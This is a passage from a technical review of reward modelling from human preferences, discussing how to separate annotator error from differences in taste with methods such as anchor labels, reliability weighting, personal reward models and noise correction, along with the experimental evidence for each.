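A high predicted variance also doesn't show whether an item is hard or subjective. People who notice the division by zero will strongly prefer the sound proof, but people who miss it may strongly prefer the flawed one. The model will then predict a wide spread, as it would for two groups with opposite tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately use one term, *hidden context*, for anything that affects the label but isn't an input to the reward model, including differences in taste and noisy judgement.

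The shape of the distribution doesn't solve this problem either. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict a distribution with several peaks, and the model did so more often when human ratings of a response disagreed more. Two peaks suggest that raters fall into two groups, but one group may have missed an error.

Predicting a spread of scores can still help when developers know what causes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested how often the models preferred a response produced by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, to a safe response. An ordinary model trained on all the data did so 25% of the time. A model that predicted a distribution of scores did so 32% of the time when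 the researchers compared average scores, but only 13% when they compared the low end of each distribution. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66% either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

The low end was useful here because a jailbroken response scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. On matters of taste, the same rule favours bland responses. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one group loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and everyone gives medium ones a 1. A rule that penalises spread would choose the medium summary, which no group likes very much. A Borda count would choose it too.

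### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues make the spread measurable by adding *anchor labels*, which record whether a single response is better than a fixed standard. Every response gets one label for a low standard and one for a high standard. Suppose these standards are scores of −1 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the low standard and 16% put it above the high one, a bell curve that fits these figures has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two standards are enough to determine both the mean and the spread.

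For reward models trained on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73% to 78–82%. The anchored models also chose better responses from a set of candidates and held up better when Fang and colleagues used them to train a language model. But they did no better on PPE-P than an ordinary model with soft labels.

Fang and colleagues took their anchors from another reward model or from AI judges rather than from people. The models they compared against used neither source, so the improvement may come from learning the stronger model's judgments rather than from a better estimate of the spread. A reward model also gives the same response the same score every time, so anchors based on its scores contain no information about how people differ. A project could test the idea properly by asking several annotators whether each response is poor, acceptable or excellent. Even then, a proof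 with a hidden error would have a wide spread, because some annotators would miss the error.

### Correcting for individual annotators

Developers who know who gave each label can give some annotators less influence. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability for each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref while training the model. It lowers the reliability of annotators whose labels keep conflicting with the preferences the model is learning. Those preferences come mostly from the majority, so someone with unusual taste will look unreliable, as in Dawid–Skene. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* also drops pairs that it predicts to be ties. This keeps the model from learning a false winner, but it may remove pairs on which people have strong, opposing views.

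Other methods give each comparison its own weight. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the weight w is the chance that a label reports the true preference instead of its opposite:

P(observed label) = 0.5 + (w − 0.5) × m

Here m measures how strongly the model's preference supports the label, from −1 to 1. As in Jin and Zhu's model, a 60% chance can come from a clear preference that annotators often get wrong (w = 0.6, m = 1) or from accurate labels on a close question (w = 1, m = 0.2). The method chooses between them by assuming that most comparisons are reliable, which is reasonable for a set of factual questions but not for a set of questions about taste.

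Correcting for how people use a rating scale, as Raj did, is safer because it doesn't treat unusual opinions as errors. In one further experiment, Raj used corrected and uncorrected scores to train a language model. Training remained stable with corrected scores, but with uncorrected scores it broke down once the model had moved far enough from its original version. The correction might have helped by shrinking the scores rather than by accounting for differences between people. Multiplying every score by a number below 1 has the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, so an experiment should compare the correction with raising that penalty.

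### Shared preference factors

Some reward models estimate a few scoring functions shared by all annotators and a separate set of weights for each annotator. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes one such method, low-rank reward modelling. If one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail, an annotator's score for a response might be 0.8 times the brevity score plus 0.2 times the detail score. The functions rarely have such clear meanings, because training finds the ones that best predict the labels. The method resembles Jin and Zhu's latent preferences, but it works on new responses because the functions take text as input. It also needs few labels for each new person, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate someone's weights.

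Freedman then has a "jury" of these personal reward models rank several candidate responses and vote on them. The developer can choose the voting rule explicitly instead of getting a Borda count by default, and in Freedman's tests this choice substantially changed the outcome. However, the annotators in those tests were simulated, with moral views meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so the tests don't show how well the method recovers real people's tastes.

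The method also assumes that all annotators are equally prone to mistakes. Like MiCRo, it can therefore treat errors caused by a lack of ability as preferences. Reward models trained on the labels of people who can't follow the algebra would then vote for flawed proofs. A project that uses this method should include pairs with known answers and either estimate each annotator's ability from them or keep factual questions out of the vote.

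### A separate reward model for each person

The most thorough approach is to train a reward model on one person's labels alone. To show that it has learned that person's taste rather than general quality, researchers have to compare it with models trained on other people's labels. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for taste in research ideas. Two PhD researchers and three AI models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and Gu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of ratings. They measured how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two ideas a given researcher had rated higher.

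| Ratings to predict | Own reward model | Other PhD researcher's model | Models trained on AI ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First PhD researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54–67% |
| Second PhD researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% | 46–62% |

Each researcher's own model was the most accurate, but the first researcher's model led the second's by only 1.9 points. Gu and colleagues report margins of error of about 3 points for similar comparisons, so this lead could be due to chance. The 5.3-point lead for the second researcher probably isn't. The two researchers clearly had a lot in common with each other, and much less with the AI models. Part of that larger difference may exist because only the models trained on AI ratings also received a review of the relevant literature as input.

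Gu and colleagues used each reward model to train a small language model to propose ideas. The PhD researchers preferred their own model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Someone choosing at random would pick their own model at least 19 times about 10% of the time. These comparisons also don't test personal taste, because a generally better model would win them too. A more informative test is to have each judge choose between ideas from their own model and from someone else's. Gu and colleagues ran this test only with the three AI raters, all of which preferred their own model's ideas.

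A personal reward model also learns a person's regular mistakes. Two thousand ratings per person is also far more than most projects can collect. But Shirali and colleagues show that less demanding methods have limits. Even when every group labels every pair, a direct method such as DPO is guaranteed to find the model with the highest average satisfaction only if it ignores every pair on which the groups disagree. A method that reliably uses all the data needs separate reward models.

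### Better labels for hard pairs

None of these methods supplies the information that the flawed proof is wrong, which has to come from experts or from annotators who have seen the evidence. Clearer instructions can also increase agreement. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of responses about images, expert annotators judged whether responses were correct. The share of unanimous judgements rose from 61% to 75% after the researchers improved the instructions. Some of the earlier disagreement came from details the images didn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The increase in agreement doesn't establish that the labels became more accurate or that models trained on them would be better.

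Experts can't check everything, so Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to correct the rest. Their method estimates how often annotators' labels are flipped for each response, by adjusting these rates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar responses. If annotators give the wrong label 40% of the time whichever label is right, the corrected share is:

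(observed share − flip rate) / (1 − 2 × flip rate) = (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.8) = 1

The correction therefore turns a 60% vote into certainty, which is right for the proof pair. Pan and colleagues prove that training is unbiased if the flip rates are correct. They also report better results than other noise-correction methods, including after training a language model.

For the kettle pair, the same correction erases the preferences of the 40% who like long responses. Pan and colleagues have this problem in their own example, where one response offers practical help and the other empathy. They accept that both are reasonable, but they assume the practical one is truly better and treat votes for the other as noise. A project should use this method only on questions that experts can settle.

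Estimates of the noise in a dataset have the same weakness. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, or 39%, as probable noise. But this dataset mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained on both can treat a label that is correct for one as an error, so some of the flagged labels may be correct.

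### Whether hard pairs harm training

A model may not benefit from training on a hard pair, even when the label is right. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that difficult pairs made DPO work less well. They split the data in half, trained models on one half, and measured the loss on each pair in the other half. A high loss means that a model trained on other pairs gave that pair's label a low probability. Language models trained only on the half of the data with the lowest loss won 9–16% more often on a standard benchmark than models trained on all of it.

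Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs are beyond what the model can learn. As evidence, they found that the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. To test whether the hard pairs were just mislabelled, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, which didn't help.

Differences in taste could explain part of the result. If a model correctly predicts a 60–40 split, a vote for the popular response has a loss of 0.51 and a vote for the other has a loss of 0.92. Removing the pairs with the highest loss therefore removes minority votes first. Reversing those labels wouldn't help either, because it would replace the minority's preferences with the majority's. Removing them would still raise scores on a benchmark that rewards the majority's preferences. The labels in UltraFeedback, the larger of the two datasets Gao and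 colleagues used, came from an AI model, so the study doesn't show how much of this happens with human votes.

Other studies give different advice. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest score gaps, because they are the most informative. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), pairs with small score gaps were poor training data, but training on even the worst of them didn't make the model worse than it was before. The studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. A small gap can mean that two responses are about equally good, and a high loss can mean that the label is surprising, but neither measures how often people miss the right answer.

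A project therefore shouldn't delete pairs just because annotators found them hard. Correctly labelled proofs with hidden errors may be the most useful training examples for a reward model. A better approach is to correct the labels, then train with and without the hardest pairs and compare the results on a separate set of expert-checked items. The comparison needs repeating for larger models because they seem to benefit from more of the difficult data.

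### Whether separating the causes improves the final model

A brief search found no study showing that a language model improves when developers separate difficulty from subjectivity in human labels before training. Several of the methods above improved a reward model or a language model, but each either treated all disagreement the same way or corrected for something else.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closest to making the distinction. It identifies annotation errors by logical inconsistencies and separates them from subjective disagreement, which its reward model represents as a distribution of scores. However, it counts disagreement as subjective only when people agree on which response is better. This includes disagreement over how much better the short kettle response is, but excludes people who prefer the long one.

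Gu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that separating taste from quality helps. Their training reward combined a personal taste score with separate penalties for faults such as misrepresenting earlier research. They removed each part in turn and had an AI model, whose taste they were trying to match, compare the results with those of the full version. It preferred the full version in 51 of 76 comparisons against the version without the taste score, and in 69 of 76 against the version without the penalties. The evidence is indirect because the experiment separated two goals rather than two causes of disagreement, and no human judged the results.

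A direct test could train four language models on one set of contested pairs. One would learn from majority labels and another from soft labels. A third would learn from expert labels on the hard pairs and from separate vote shares for each preference group on the taste pairs. A fourth would get the same two kinds of label, but on contested pairs chosen at random, to check whether any improvement comes from sorting the pairs correctly rather than from the extra labelling. Experts would then count the errors in each model's responses, and new annotators from each preference group would compare the models. Detecting a 55% win rate reliably takes about 800 independent comparisons, so the test would need about that many from each group.
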